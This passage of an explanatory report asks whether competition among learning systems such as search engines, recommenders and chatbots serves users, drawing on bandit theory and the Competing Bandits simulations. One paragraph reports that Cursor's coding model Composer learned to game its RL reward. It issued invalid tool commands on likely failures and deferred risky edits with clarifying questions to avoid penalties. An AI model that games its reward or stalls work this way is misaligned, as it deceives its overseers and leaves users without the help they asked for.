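# Does market competition among learning algorithms make them serve users better?

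## How competition is supposed to help users, and what changes when products learn

Search engines, recommender systems and AI chatbots learn from the people who use them. A search engine records which links its users click, and a music service records which songs they skip. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six chatbot companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that all six appear to train their models on users' chats by default. A firm that gains a user in such a market therefore gains both a customer and a source of data.

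Economists have long held that competition between firms makes products better for the people who buy them. Research on whether this holds when the product is a learning algorithm is newer and has mixed results, mostly because researchers make different assumptions about users, data and firms. They also use different names for the competing firm, such as platform, principal or learner. This report uses *provider* to mean a firm that offers a learning system and competes for users. A provider's *market share* is the fraction of users who choose it, and most formal models assume that providers try to maximize it.

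### The ordinary argument

The idea that competition makes sellers serve their customers better is at least as old as Adam Smith, who attacked the trade guilds of European towns in Book I, Chapter X of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). The guilds claimed that they kept up the standard of work. Smith replied that customers are a workman's real discipline, because the fear of losing their business "restrains his frauds and corrects his negligence". A guild's exclusive right to a trade weakened that discipline. Smith wrote that anyone who wanted tolerable work had to have it done in the suburbs, where workmen had no such privilege and depended on their reputation, and then smuggle it into town.

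American antitrust law rests on the same belief. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Soc. of Professional Engineers v. U. S.* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would tempt engineers to do inferior and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence, reasoning that free choice among rival offers improves "quality, service, safety, and durability" as well as price. It accepted that there might be occasional exceptions, but held that the statute does not allow judges to ask whether competition is good or bad, so courts presume the benefit instead of testing it in each case.

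In a simple example of the argument, two firms, A and B, offer the same subscription service to 1,000 people at a fixed price of $10 a month. They compete only on quality, measured by monthly spending per subscriber. Subscribers notice every difference in quality and all choose the better service, or split evenly if the two are equal. They cancel if quality falls below $2. A firm with no rival would therefore spend $2 and keep $8 per subscriber, or $8,000 a month in total.

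Now suppose both firms are in the market and each spends $4 per subscriber. Each has 500 subscribers and earns $3,000. If A raises its spending to $4.10, it takes the whole market and earns $5,900. B's best reply is then to spend slightly more than A. Both firms have the same incentive at every level below $10. Even at $9.80, where each earns only $100, a firm that spends one cent more earns $190. The increases stop when both spend the full $10, because a firm that spent more would lose money on every subscriber and one that spent less would have no subscribers.

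Economists call such a resting point an *equilibrium*, meaning that no provider can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the model also treats users as players, the same must be true of each user. A microeconomics textbook from Macmillan illustrates price competition, known as Bertrand competition, with two stores that sell the same games console. They undercut each other until the price falls to the $150 that the console costs them. This result requires only two firms, and adding more does not change it.

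The example assumes that subscribers can judge quality, that a firm's quality does not depend on how many subscribers it has, and that one service suits all 1,000 people. It also assumes that subscribers always take the provider that looks best. This is one *choice rule*, a description of how users pick a provider. Under other choice rules, users only usually take the one that looks best, or choose partly from habit or at random. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 subscribers never compare, and that 100 of them stay with each firm out of habit. If both firms are spending $10 per subscriber, A can cut its spending to $2, lose everyone who does compare, and still make $8 on each of its 100 loyal subscribers. It would then earn $800 instead of nothing, so $10 is no longer a resting point.

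### How learning products break the conditions

Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, describe the conventional view that users "vote with their feet" and so force firms to cater to them. They give a reason to doubt this view for products that run on user data, which is that the quality one person gets depends on what other people have chosen. *Competing Bandits* (2017), a theoretical paper on rival learning systems, describes users as having three roles: they are customers who bring in revenue, they generate the data from which the system learns, and they choose among the systems. The conventional view accounts for users as customers and choosers, but not as sources of data.

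Users often can't judge the quality of what a learning system gives them. Someone who uses a search engine never sees the better page that the ranking left out, and someone who asks a chatbot a medical question usually does so because they don't know the answer. Many ordinary goods and services have this problem too, since few people can assess a surgeon or a car mechanic. But a learning system also learns from its users' judgements, so a misled user both gets a bad result and adds an error to the training data for the next version.

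The condition that quality does not depend on the number of customers fails more plainly. More users bring more data, the data improve the product, and the better product brings more users. This *data feedback loop* also runs in reverse, so a provider that loses users loses data, and its product falls further behind. If the loop is strong enough, the market may *tip*, or drift towards one dominant provider.

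Suppose that data from all 1,000 subscribers would improve either firm's service as much as another $4 of spending per subscriber, and that fewer subscribers bring proportionately less. A already has everyone. B has no data, so even if it spends its whole $10, it can offer a quality of only $10. A can beat that by spending $6.01, because the data bring its quality to $10.01, and it keeps $3.99 per subscriber. Competition still makes A spend far more than it otherwise would, but subscribers end up only one cent better off than in the market without data, and nearly all the value of their data goes to A. If B offered to spend $8 and everyone moved there together, they would get a quality of $12. Anyone who moved alone would get about $8, so nobody moves. Economists disagree about how strong the loop is in practice, and Google and Bing are the familiar test case. Some, including Hal Varian,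 argue that diminishing returns to data weaken the loop. *Competing Bandits* (2020), a later paper with the same main title, disputes this.

The remaining assumption is that one product suits everyone. A provider collects data from the people who chose it, and *Competing AI* (2020) stresses that they are not an unbiased sample of the population. Suppose two music services start out alike, except that one happens to attract more jazz listeners. It learns more about jazz, recommends jazz better and attracts more jazz listeners, but it learns little about anyone else. This is *specialisation*, in which a provider's model becomes good for some groups of users and worse for others, so "better quality" no longer means the same thing for every user. Specialisation can benefit users when each group has a provider that fits it, but the freedom to switch does little to help a person whom no provider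 has learned to serve.

### Learning by trial and error

Another difficulty is that many learning products find out only about the options they try. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but learns nothing about the headlines it didn't show. Computer scientists call this a *bandit problem*, meaning a repeated choice among options of unknown value in which the chooser sees only the chosen option's result. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but have different payouts. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the original motivation to medical trials, in which doctors want to learn which treatment works while harming as few patients as possible.

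Choosing where to eat lunch is an everyday example. Your usual café is worth 5 points out of 10 every time. A new place has opened, and you think there is a 40 percent chance that it is excellent, worth 10, and a 60 percent chance that it is dreadful, worth 0. A first visit is therefore worth 4 points on average, less than the usual 5. A *greedy algorithm* always takes the option that looks best on current data, so a greedy diner would never try the new place. But a single visit would show whether it is excellent or dreadful. You lose 1 point on average on that visit, then have a 40 percent chance of gaining 5 points at every later lunch, an average gain of 2 points per lunch. *Exploration* means choosing an option that may be worse now to learn something useful for later. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a noisier version of this choice, with one safe option and one risky one, as their running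 example.

*Regret* measures how much an algorithm loses by not knowing the best option from the start. Over T rounds it is

R = T × m − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T),

where m is the average reward of the best option and m₁, m₂ and so on are the average rewards of the options that the algorithm actually chose in each round. Say a news site has two headlines. Readers click on the duller one 5 percent of the time and on the better one 8 percent of the time, but the site doesn't know these rates. It shows each headline to 20 visitors. The better headline has roughly a one in five chance of getting no clicks at all in so short a test. If that happens while the duller one gets a click, a greedy site shows the duller one from then on, and its mistake never comes to light because it collects no more data on the alternative. After 1,000 visitors its regret is about 29 clicks, and it keeps growing at the same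 rate.

Exploring on purpose guards against this, but some methods work much better than others. The simplest method tests every option a fixed number of times and then sticks with the apparent winner. An adaptive algorithm keeps testing each option until there is strong evidence against it. Slivkins proves that, with two options, the guaranteed limit on regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power of two thirds for the fixed test and roughly as the square root of T for the adaptive one. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, those limits are 10,000 and 1,000.

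A diner who risks a bad lunch at an unfamiliar restaurant benefits later from what they learn. When a provider experiments, today's users bear the risk, but much of the benefit goes to future users. Competition gives today's users somewhere else to go. Some may leave before the product improves, and the provider then loses the data they would have supplied.

### What users want, and what providers can measure

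Winning subscribers and serving them well were the same thing in the subscription example, but they can differ when products learn. *User welfare* is how well users do by their own interests. Market share measures how many people choose a provider, whatever their reasons. Algorithms usually learn from clicks, ratings and time spent, which measure approval or attention. The news site above, for example, aimed to maximise clicks, so its regret would be zero if it found the most clickable headline, whether or not anyone was glad to have read the article.

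Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the gap between what people consume and what they want with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take them away, and would eat more in either case. A bowl of salad wouldn't raise this doubt. Their formal model splits the user into an impulsive self, which continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. A longer session would indicate a happier user if only the forward-looking self made decisions, but when the impulsive self makes some of them, it can indicate either a happier or a less happy user.

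The platform in this model is designed to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that what they do shows what they prefer. Not every such failure, then, comes from greed. Competition gives a provider a stronger motive to please users, but it doesn't help the provider distinguish what they value from what they consume on impulse. In the model, however, a user's forward-looking self decides whether to visit the platform at all. Providers that compete for people's considered decision to come back may therefore face better incentives than providers that compete for minutes of attention, at least if people choose among rivals as deliberately as they do in the model.

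Measured approval can also go wrong because of accidental flaws in how the reward is designed. Cursor, which makes programming software, retrains its coding model, Composer, on real users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns those responses into a numerical reward for reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. At first the company threw out examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its software tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since these never earned it a bad score. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers caught both problems and changed the reward.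 They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but Cursor's two examples show how easily that condition can fail.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on rival learning systems ranges from theorems to field experiments. A theorem shows what must follow from a set of assumptions. One valid counterexample disproves the claim that competition always serves users, but doesn't show how often real markets resemble it. Simulations can handle models too complex to solve on paper, such as those in which reputations, data and choices all affect one another. Their results hold for the settings the researchers ran and may hold for others.

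Field experiments change one thing at random for real people and can show what that change causes, usually in one market over a fairly short time. They seldom show what would happen if every provider responded. Records from deployed products cover far more people under real commercial pressure, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether competition caused the results. Company documents can be even weaker evidence of cause and effect. The privacy policies that King and colleagues read are good evidence that chatbot developers train on their users' conversations, but they don't show how much the chatbots improve as a result.

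## Two firms that must experiment on their own users

A provider that experiments on its users risks losing them to a rival that doesn't. In 2017 Yishay Mansour, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Zhiwei Steven Wu built a mathematical model of this risk in *Competing Bandits*. Aridor, Liu and colleagues followed it with computer simulations in *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019). An expanded *Competing Bandits*, which a computer science journal published in February 2025, combines the model and the simulations. In the model, competition often gives firms a reason to adopt worse learning algorithms.

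### The model

Two providers face the same bandit problem. They have the same list of options, such as different ways of ranking search results, and each option pleases a fixed but unknown fraction of users. Users arrive one at a time. Each user picks a provider, the provider picks an option, and the user is either satisfied (a reward of 1) or not (a reward of 0). Only the chosen provider sees the result, and the other doesn't learn that the user came. Each provider commits to a learning algorithm before the first user arrives and tries to maximize its market share.

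In the theoretical version, users know which algorithm each provider runs, how many users came before them, and how likely each option is to be good. They don't know which provider earlier users chose or how those choices turned out. They use what they know to work out their chance of being satisfied at each provider. Under the strictest choice rule, every user picks the provider with the higher chance and tosses a coin if the two are equal.

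### Why the greedy provider wins

To turn the lunch example from the previous section into a market, suppose that two providers can each use a safe option, which satisfies 50 percent of users, or a risky one, which has a 40 percent chance of satisfying everyone and a 60 percent chance of satisfying no one. Provider A is greedy and always uses the safe option. Provider B uses the safe option for its first two users, tries the risky one on its third, and then sticks with whichever is better. B's third user has a 40 percent chance of being satisfied, 10 percentage points lower than with the safe option. Every later user of B has a 70 percent chance (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7).

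The first two users to arrive see no difference between the providers and toss a coin. The third knows that B will experiment on its own third user, but doesn't know how many users B has had. There is a one in four chance that both earlier users went to B. The third user's chance of being satisfied at B is therefore

¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.475,

against 0.5 at A, and the third user picks A. The fourth user can work all this out, and so knows that B has gained nobody since. The sum comes to 0.475 again, and it does so for the fifth user and the thousandth. B never gets to run its test. Out of 1,000 users it serves one on average, and about 500 of the 1,000 leave satisfied. If a single provider had served everyone and tested the risky option on the first user, the figure would have been about 700.

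The general proof has the same two steps. Suppose that A is greedy and that B first departs from the greedy choice with its nth user. Until then the two providers behave identically, so users split evenly between them and each is equally likely to have had any given number of users. The greedy choice maximizes the current user's expected reward, so B's nth user gets a lower expected reward than the greedy choice would give. The nth user to arrive knows they might be B's nth user, so they expect slightly less from B than from A and choose A. Every later user also chooses A, because a greedy algorithm's expected reward never falls as it gets more data, and B's stays the same without new data.

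The proof holds however small the sacrifice is and however much B would have learned from it. Being greedy is therefore a provider's safest choice whatever its rival does. A greedy provider wins half the market against another greedy provider, and against any other algorithm it wins half of the early users on average and all the later ones. The only equilibrium is for both providers to be greedy, because if one isn't, the other can take more than half the market by being greedy.

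The result also depends heavily on how ties are broken. If every undecided user goes to A, A can win the whole market with an algorithm that always uses the option that looked best at the start and never learns from its data. If undecided users instead choose by a coin flip biased towards A, A wins every user after the first few, under mild conditions.

How much users lose depends on how badly greedy algorithms perform, which varies. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when these algorithms fail. It depends on whether there is a decoy, meaning a false picture of the options that is right about the option now in use but wrongly makes it the best. The news site that got stuck on its duller headline in the previous section had such a picture, which was right about that headline and wrong only about the other one. If a decoy exists, a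 greedy algorithm that starts with one result per option has some chance of settling on the worse option forever. If none exists, the algorithm's regret grows only slowly.

Most of the problems studied have decoys. There are none when, for instance, the success rates of two options add up to a known total, because learning about one then reveals the other. A greedy algorithm can also do well when users are very varied and one simple formula predicts what suits each of them, since the variety supplies much of the information that experiments would have. In products like these, pushing providers towards greedy algorithms may do users little harm. Starting with more data is a less reliable way to keep a greedy algorithm from getting stuck. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes earlier proofs that this can happen with substantial probability even when the algorithm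 begins with many samples.

### Users who sometimes choose at random

Suppose that a fifth of users ignore quality and choose at random, perhaps because they have never heard that one provider is better. Each provider is then sure of at least 10 percent of users. In the example, the third user and the next few still prefer A if they compare, but B has a small chance of getting each of them anyway. Each new arrival is therefore a little more confident that B has finished its test. The eighth user's chance of being satisfied at B is 0.496, and the ninth's is 0.502. From the ninth user on, everyone who compares picks B, which ends up with about 894 of the first 1,000. They choose B because it has probably run its test, even though they don't know the result.

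*Competing Bandits* proves a general version for algorithms whose expected quality never falls as they gain users. (B's plan breaks this condition for one user, but the mechanism is the same.) Let a(n) and b(n) be the expected shortfalls of A and B at their nth user, meaning the gap between the best option's average reward and what that user gets. Let ε be the share of users that each provider is sure of. B eventually wins everyone who compares if, from some n onwards,

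b(εn/2) < a(n)/2.

The condition requires B to have less than half A's shortfall even when B has learned from only a small fraction as many users. A much better algorithm can meet it, though this may take a long time. The shortfall shrinks roughly as 1 divided by the square root of n for a good adaptive algorithm, and as 1 divided by the cube root of n for one that experiments at a preset rate. With ε at 0.1, and ignoring constants, the adaptive algorithm meets the condition against the preset-rate one after 512,000 users. Against a greedy algorithm whose shortfall stays at 0.1, it needs about 8,000. The guarantee begins at these points, but the better algorithm may pull ahead much sooner.

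There is a catch, which is that a provider can beat almost any exploring algorithm with a greedier copy of it. For each user, the copy flips a weighted coin. With probability p it uses the option that looks best on its current data and throws the result away. Otherwise it does what the original would have done. (Up to the original's first departure from greed, the two are identical.) Users who compare prefer the copy, since it is less likely to experiment on them. With ε at 0.1 the copy gets 90 percent of users. If p is one half it learns from half of those, or 45 percent of the market, while the original learns from 10 percent. In general the copy wins if

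(1 − ε)(1 − p) > ε,

which here means any p below 8/9. A provider could waste almost nine tenths of its data and still beat the algorithm it copied.

A still greedier copy can then beat the first one, and so on until the algorithm never explores. But if a fully greedy algorithm learns badly enough, a much better one beats it. The providers can therefore keep responding to each other in a cycle, with no equilibrium in which each uses a single algorithm. If they must instead choose from a short list of standard algorithms, and one is far better than the others, both choose that one. *Competing Bandits* presents the short list as the more realistic case, since firms choose between types of algorithm and not between small variations. That is fair for the initial decision to build a system. But once the system is running, a firm can easily reduce the share of traffic that goes to experiments,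 which is roughly what the greedy copy does.

Under a third choice rule, the probability of picking a provider rises smoothly with its lead in quality. Two providers of nearly equal quality then get nearly equal numbers of users, so the one that explores no longer has to learn from very few. It needs only a modest advantage in the long run, such as a shortfall one fifth smaller with slightly fewer users. The guaranteed gain is also small. Suppose the probability of choosing a provider rises by half a percentage point for each point of extra quality, and the weaker provider's shortfall is 0.1. The theorem then guarantees the better provider 50.25 percent of users. Competition favours the better algorithm here, but even a small cost of building it could easily outweigh the guaranteed gain.

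### Two thousand simulated users

The theorems mostly describe what happens eventually, and they assume users never see how well a provider has done. Each simulation instead follows 2,000 users, who see only a reputation score for each provider and choose the provider with the higher score. The score is the average reward of the last 100 users who chose that provider. Before the simulation begins, each provider serves 20, 250 or 500 users without competition to establish a starting reputation.

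There are ten options in each run, and three types of problem:

- In *needle in a haystack*, one option satisfies 70 percent of users and the other nine satisfy 50 percent.
- In the *uniform* problem, each option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 25 to 75 percent.
- In the *heavy-tailed* problem, success rates near 0 and 100 percent are common, so there are some excellent options and some terrible ones.

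The researchers drew 1,000 sets of success rates for each type and ran every pair of algorithms on the same draws. They compared a greedy algorithm with two that explore. *Epsilon-greedy* picks an option at random 5 percent of the time and is otherwise greedy. *Thompson sampling* keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and uses the option with the highest draw. This way it keeps testing options that might be good and gradually drops the others. Without competition, Thompson sampling does best in the long run and the greedy algorithm does worst.

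When providers compete, the results in *Competing Bandits* depend on the problem and on how much time they had to prepare. The table shows the average market share of the algorithm named first, with a margin of error of up to three percentage points.

| Problem and pairing | 20 users first | 250 users first | 500 users first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed: Thompson vs greedy | 31% | 72% | 75% |
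| Uniform: Thompson vs greedy | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| Needle: Thompson vs greedy | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| Heavy-tailed: greedy vs epsilon-greedy | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| Uniform: greedy vs epsilon-greedy | 50% | 46% | 45% |
| Needle: greedy vs epsilon-greedy | 42% | 41% | 39% |

With little preparation, both providers choose the greedy algorithm in the heavy-tailed and uniform problems. The uniform result is weaker because greedy and epsilon-greedy do equally well there, and the tie was broken in favour of the algorithm that needs fewer resources to run. The earlier runs by Aridor and colleagues show the same pattern, with Thompson sampling getting 29, 46 and 64 percent against the greedy algorithm in the first column.

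The exception is needle in a haystack, where Thompson sampling beats the greedy algorithm from the start, even though every user picks the provider with the higher score. No option in this problem is much worse than the rest, so experimenting does little harm, and Thompson sampling finds the good option quickly. In the other two problems, it spends its early rounds on some bad options and usually has the lower reputation for a while. With a longer preparation, it can get through this period before users have a choice. The theorems allow no such exceptions under strict choice, mainly because the greedy algorithm in them starts out knowing how likely each option is to be good, while in the simulations it has to start from a guess.

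On the heavy-tailed problem, the greedy algorithm also beat epsilon-greedy even after 500 users of preparation, although epsilon-greedy has the better average reputation when each runs alone. The greedy algorithm either finds a very good option and stays with it, doing slightly better than an algorithm that keeps experimenting, or gets stuck and does much worse. Users only compare which score is higher, not by how much. A provider that is usually slightly ahead but sometimes far behind can therefore win a larger share of users, even though they would be better off on average with its rival.

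### The death spiral

A provider whose experiments drive users away collects less data, so it improves more slowly and loses still more users. Aridor and colleagues call this a *death spiral*. They measured it by recording the last time two successive users chose different providers, after which one provider gets every user. *Competing Bandits* reports that when Thompson sampling competed with the greedy algorithm after 20 users of preparation, this last switch came on average at user 68 of 2,000 in the heavy-tailed problem, 180 in needle in a haystack and 260 in the uniform problem. After 500 users of preparation, the averages were between 550 and 880.

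The short averages are good evidence that small early differences decide these markets, but "spiral" may be the wrong word for many of the runs. In the heavy-tailed and uniform problems, the median was zero with 20 users of preparation, so in at least half of the runs every user went to the same provider from the start. A score based on 20 yes-or-no results can easily be off by 11 percentage points by chance. Once a provider has no users, its score can't change, so it gets another chance only if the leader's score falls below its own. Real users are probably more forgiving, since they hear about improvements, see advertisements and try things again after a year.

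Users who choose at random help Thompson sampling in the simulations too, though slowly. When 10 percent of users chose at random in the heavy-tailed problem, its share against the greedy algorithm rose from 43 percent after 2,000 users to 66 percent after 5,000 and 76 percent after 10,000. When nobody chose at random, its share stayed at about 30 percent. In the uniform problem, it didn't pass half until some time between 5,000 and 10,000 users. A large search engine gets that many users quickly, but a small firm, or one trying to learn about a rare kind of request, could wait a long time.

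### Arriving early or late

The researchers then gave one provider, the incumbent, a head start. It served users alone before the second provider, the entrant, arrived. During that time, the incumbent could experiment freely because its users had no other provider to switch to.

In the heavy-tailed problem, an incumbent with a head start of 200 users won at least 88 percent of later users if it used Thompson sampling, whichever algorithm the entrant chose. A greedy incumbent won between 70 and 83 percent. Thompson sampling was the incumbent's best choice in all three types of problem. The entrant's best choice in the heavy-tailed problem was to be greedy, which won it 12 percent of users, compared with 0.3 percent for Thompson sampling. In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, it did better with Thompson sampling, winning 17 percent of users rather than 9 percent.

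An incumbent needs a long enough head start to benefit from experimenting. When the head start lasted only 50 users in the heavy-tailed problem, an incumbent facing a greedy entrant kept 67 percent of the market with a greedy algorithm but 61 percent with Thompson sampling, because it had begun to experiment and hadn't had time to benefit.

An incumbent has both more data and a more established reputation. To separate the effects of these advantages, the researchers ran one version in which the incumbent's algorithm discarded the data it had collected before the entrant arrived, and another in which the incumbent's reputation score excluded that period. The table shows a greedy entrant's share of the heavy-tailed market in each case.

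| Incumbent's lead (200 users) | Incumbent uses Thompson sampling | Incumbent is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 50% |
| Reputation only | 34% | 33% |
| Data only | 15% | 33% |
| Both | 12% | 30% |

Against a greedy incumbent, the two advantages are worth the same. Against one that uses Thompson sampling, the data matter far more, because the incumbent learns much more from well-chosen experiments on 200 users than it would from repeating whatever looked best 200 times. The head start is a tenth as long as the contest that follows, yet it largely decides the outcome. *Competing Bandits* argues from this that studies of how fast a product improves with data understate the advantage of having it, since a small difference in quality can bring a large difference in users. The argument is sound for a market where everyone notices every difference. These simulations can't show how much extra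 data are worth to real search engines, which would have to be measured.

Users did best in markets where one firm had a head start. Their total regret, which *Competing Bandits* reports only in charts, was lowest when the incumbent used Thompson sampling and the later entrant was greedy. It was then close to what it would have been under a single provider running Thompson sampling for everyone. Two greedy providers that entered together served users about as badly as a greedy monopolist, and adding more greedy providers left users no better off and sometimes slightly worse off. This is surprising because several greedy algorithms are less likely to all get stuck than a single one is, and users could be expected to move to whichever had found a good option.

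The monopolist serves users poorly partly because of how the model is set up. Its users have no alternative, so a better algorithm wins it no extra market share, and the researchers assume that it picks the cheapest one. They point out that a monopolist whose profits rose with its users' satisfaction would choose the best algorithm available, and would serve users better than two competitors could because it wouldn't have to split the data. In the simulations, users are served best when one firm has a head start, but a newcomer to that market can expect to win about an eighth of them.

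### The inverted U

Joseph Schumpeter suggested in 1942 that firms innovate most when competition is neither too weak nor too strong. A graph of innovation against competition would then be an *inverted U*. Economists usually explain this shape by the costs and profits of innovation. In *Competing Bandits*, innovation means adopting a better learning algorithm. Firms can build one for free, but the damage to their reputation while it learns discourages them from adopting it.

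The curve appears three times. The first is in the theorems. Competition is strongest when every user picks the better provider, and then no provider explores. When some users choose at random, providers adopt a new algorithm if it is much better than the alternatives. When choice varies smoothly with quality, they adopt one even if it is only somewhat better. If all users chose at random, a better algorithm would win no market share, so providers would have no reason to use it. The second curve comes from varying the fraction of users who choose at random. With none, switching from a greedy algorithm to a better one can lose a provider users. With a few, the better algorithm takes so long to catch up that the gain is small. The gain is largest at an intermediate fraction, then shrinks as quality stops affecting most users' choices.

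The third curve, from the simulations, orders firms by how much competitive pressure they are under. The monopolist uses a greedy algorithm and the incumbent uses Thompson sampling. Next come providers that enter together, and then the late entrant, both of which use a greedy algorithm except in needle in a haystack. This curve is less convincing because the incumbent and the entrant are in the same market at the same time. It describes the pressure on a particular firm, so a regulator couldn't move a whole market to the middle of it. All three curves only put a few cases in order, and nobody has measured their shape in a real industry.

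### Prices, fixed algorithms and rivals that respond

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that providers can't change their prices. Suppose each user in the example values being satisfied at $10. The third user then expects $4.75 from B and $5.00 from A, so a discount of 26 cents would bring that user to B. The fourth would be indifferent between the two, so a one-cent discount would be enough. By the fifth user, B has probably run its test and offers an expected $6.25 without any discount. Discounts totaling 27 cents would thus keep B from losing nearly the whole market, unless A offered discounts too. *Competing Bandits* accepts that prices might prevent death spirals and limits its claims to services that compete mainly on quality, such as free ones paid for by advertising. Free services can't easily charge less, though they could reward users for trying something new.

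The theorems assume that users know which algorithm each provider runs, which hardly any do in practice. The results still hold if users share the same beliefs about the algorithms, right or wrong. B therefore loses its users because they expect it to experiment, whether or not it does. A provider that experimented in secret would avoid this loss, and most online experiments are close to secret. In the simulations, secrecy wouldn't help, because bad results lower a provider's score whatever caused them.

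Each provider also picks one algorithm and never reacts to the other. The researchers defend this as realistic because learning systems are hard enough to run without adding a response to rivals, and a rival's experiments are hard to observe from outside. The assumption is reasonable over a few months but less so over several years, when a firm that was losing users would surely notice and might cut back its experiments.

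Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, dropped this assumption. In their model, two content platforms learn the tastes of one user who can switch between them at any moment, and each platform's strategy is the best reply to the other's. Competition again shifts both towards content that already seems to work, and they recommend less niche content than a monopolist would. But they don't become fully greedy unless the user cares only about the present.

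Their monopolist also differs in that it may experiment too much for the user's good, recommending niche content to learn about tastes that it will profit from later. An algorithm that plans ahead can therefore harm users under monopoly. Under competition it always benefits them, because users would leave a firm whose experiments weren't worth it to them. But when users are impatient, competing firms gain less from such an algorithm than a monopolist would, so they have less reason to pay for one.

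## Users who plan ahead, with separate or shared data

Each user in *Competing Bandits* is served once, so an experiment can only make them worse off. But someone who uses a music service for years can benefit from experiments, because what the service learns from them today can improve what they hear next month. Jagadeesan and colleagues model a market with long-term users like this.

Two providers each commit to a bandit algorithm. Then N users simultaneously choose a provider and stay with it for the whole period. In every round, each user gets a recommendation, and each provider sees the results for its own users. With shared data, it also sees the results for its rival's users. All users have the same tastes. They know both algorithms and add up the rewards they expect over the whole period, usually giving later rewards less weight. Each provider wants as many users as possible.

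The central quantity is R_A(n), the total reward a user can expect from algorithm A when n users, including that user, share it. The highest R_A(1) any algorithm can achieve is the *one-user optimum*, and the highest R_A(N) is the *N-user optimum*. The *user quality level* is what the worst-off user gets once providers and users reach an equilibrium.

### A hundred lunches a day

Suppose that 100 office workers rely on an app to choose their lunch. The usual café is worth 5 points. A new one has a 20 percent chance of being excellent, worth 10 points every time, and an 80 percent chance of being dreadful, worth 0. These are worse odds than in the earlier lunch example. The app learns which it is once any user has visited. Until then, it sends each user to the new café with probability q, and algorithms differ only in q. Users give each lunch 90 percent of the weight of the one before, so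 one point a day forever is worth 10 points in total.

A test costs the person who takes it 3 points on average. Once the app knows the answer, the average lunch is worth 6 points (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5), or 60 over the whole period. With n users,

R(n) = 60 − (1 + 3q) ÷ (1 − 0.9(1 − q)ⁿ).

The fraction measures how much is lost by not knowing the answer. Its numerator is the average daily loss while the question is open, and its denominator reflects how quickly someone answers it.

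| Chance of sending each user to the new café | 1 user | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (greedy) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 4% | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| 100% | 56.0 | 56.0 |

A lone user does best with an app that tests the new café at once, which gives the user 56 points. If this user were the whole market, competition would produce such an app, because a provider offering anything less would lose its only customer to a rival that offered the best. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for any set of algorithms, with separate or shared data, and for every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Two firms are enough for this result, as with the two games stores.

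For 100 users, the best q is about 3.5 percent. At that value, somebody almost certainly tries the new café on the first day, and few people have to. Everyone gets about 58.9 points.

### How a mediocre provider keeps everyone

Suppose all 100 users are with provider A, which sends half of them to the new café on the first day. This is wasteful because about 50 people take a test that one could have taken, and each user gets 57.5 points. Provider B uses the 4 percent algorithm and would give each user 58.9 if they all moved. But a user who moved alone would be B's only source of data, would wait 25 days on average for the test, and would get 51.8. Even the best algorithm for a lone user would give only 56, so nobody leaves A, whatever B does.

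In general, users stay with A as long as R_A(N) is at least R_B(1). A provider with all the users therefore keeps them if it gives them at least the one-user optimum. In the example, A could run the best algorithm, add sponsored lunches that leave each user 2.8 points worse off over the period, and still keep everyone. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention that advertising income of this sort could lower quality within the range, and that a provider's concern for its reputation could raise it.

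One theorem shows that with separate data, any quality level between the one-user and N-user optimum can arise in an equilibrium where both providers run the same algorithm. Another shows that quality stays within this range in every equilibrium without randomization, even if the algorithms differ. Quality cannot fall below the range because if both providers offered less than the one-user optimum, either could gain by switching to the algorithm that achieves it. Both theorems assume that an algorithm never serves a user worse because it has more users, which is true of many algorithms but not all.

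The market in this model also tips completely. Suppose that users were split between A and B, and that more users always make A better. Users stay only if their provider is at least as good now as the other would be with one more user. B must therefore be at least as good as A with one more user, which is better than A now, and A now must be at least as good as B with one more user. That would make B strictly better now than with one more user, which contradicts the assumption about data. Real markets often support several providers, which suggests that differences in taste, price or habit matter a good deal.

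The range is wider when there is more to learn. If an algorithm's total regret is the square root of the number of results it has seen, a lone user loses 100 points over 10,000 rounds. A hundred users produce a million results in that time and lose 1,000 points in total, or 10 each. In the café example, one visit reveals all there is to learn, so the range is narrower, from 56 to 58.9.

The low end of the range depends on pessimistic assumptions. The model rates each algorithm by the fewest users it could attract in any user equilibrium, so a provider sees no benefit in a better algorithm if everyone might still stay with its rival. The model also has users switch one at a time. If four of A's users left together for an app with a 30 percent chance of testing, they would get 57.6 points each, slightly more than A gives them. Noisier problems would need a larger group, but a free trial or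 a recommendation among friends could lead enough users to switch together.

The range also assumes that each user definitely picks one provider, which makes the market look better. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that users who choose by tossing coins may split their data between both providers and end up below the one-user optimum. With only two users and a one in six chance of testing, each gets 56 points if they choose the same provider and 54 if they choose different ones. With coin tosses, they choose the same provider half the time, so each averages 55 points.

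### Why shared data discourage exploration

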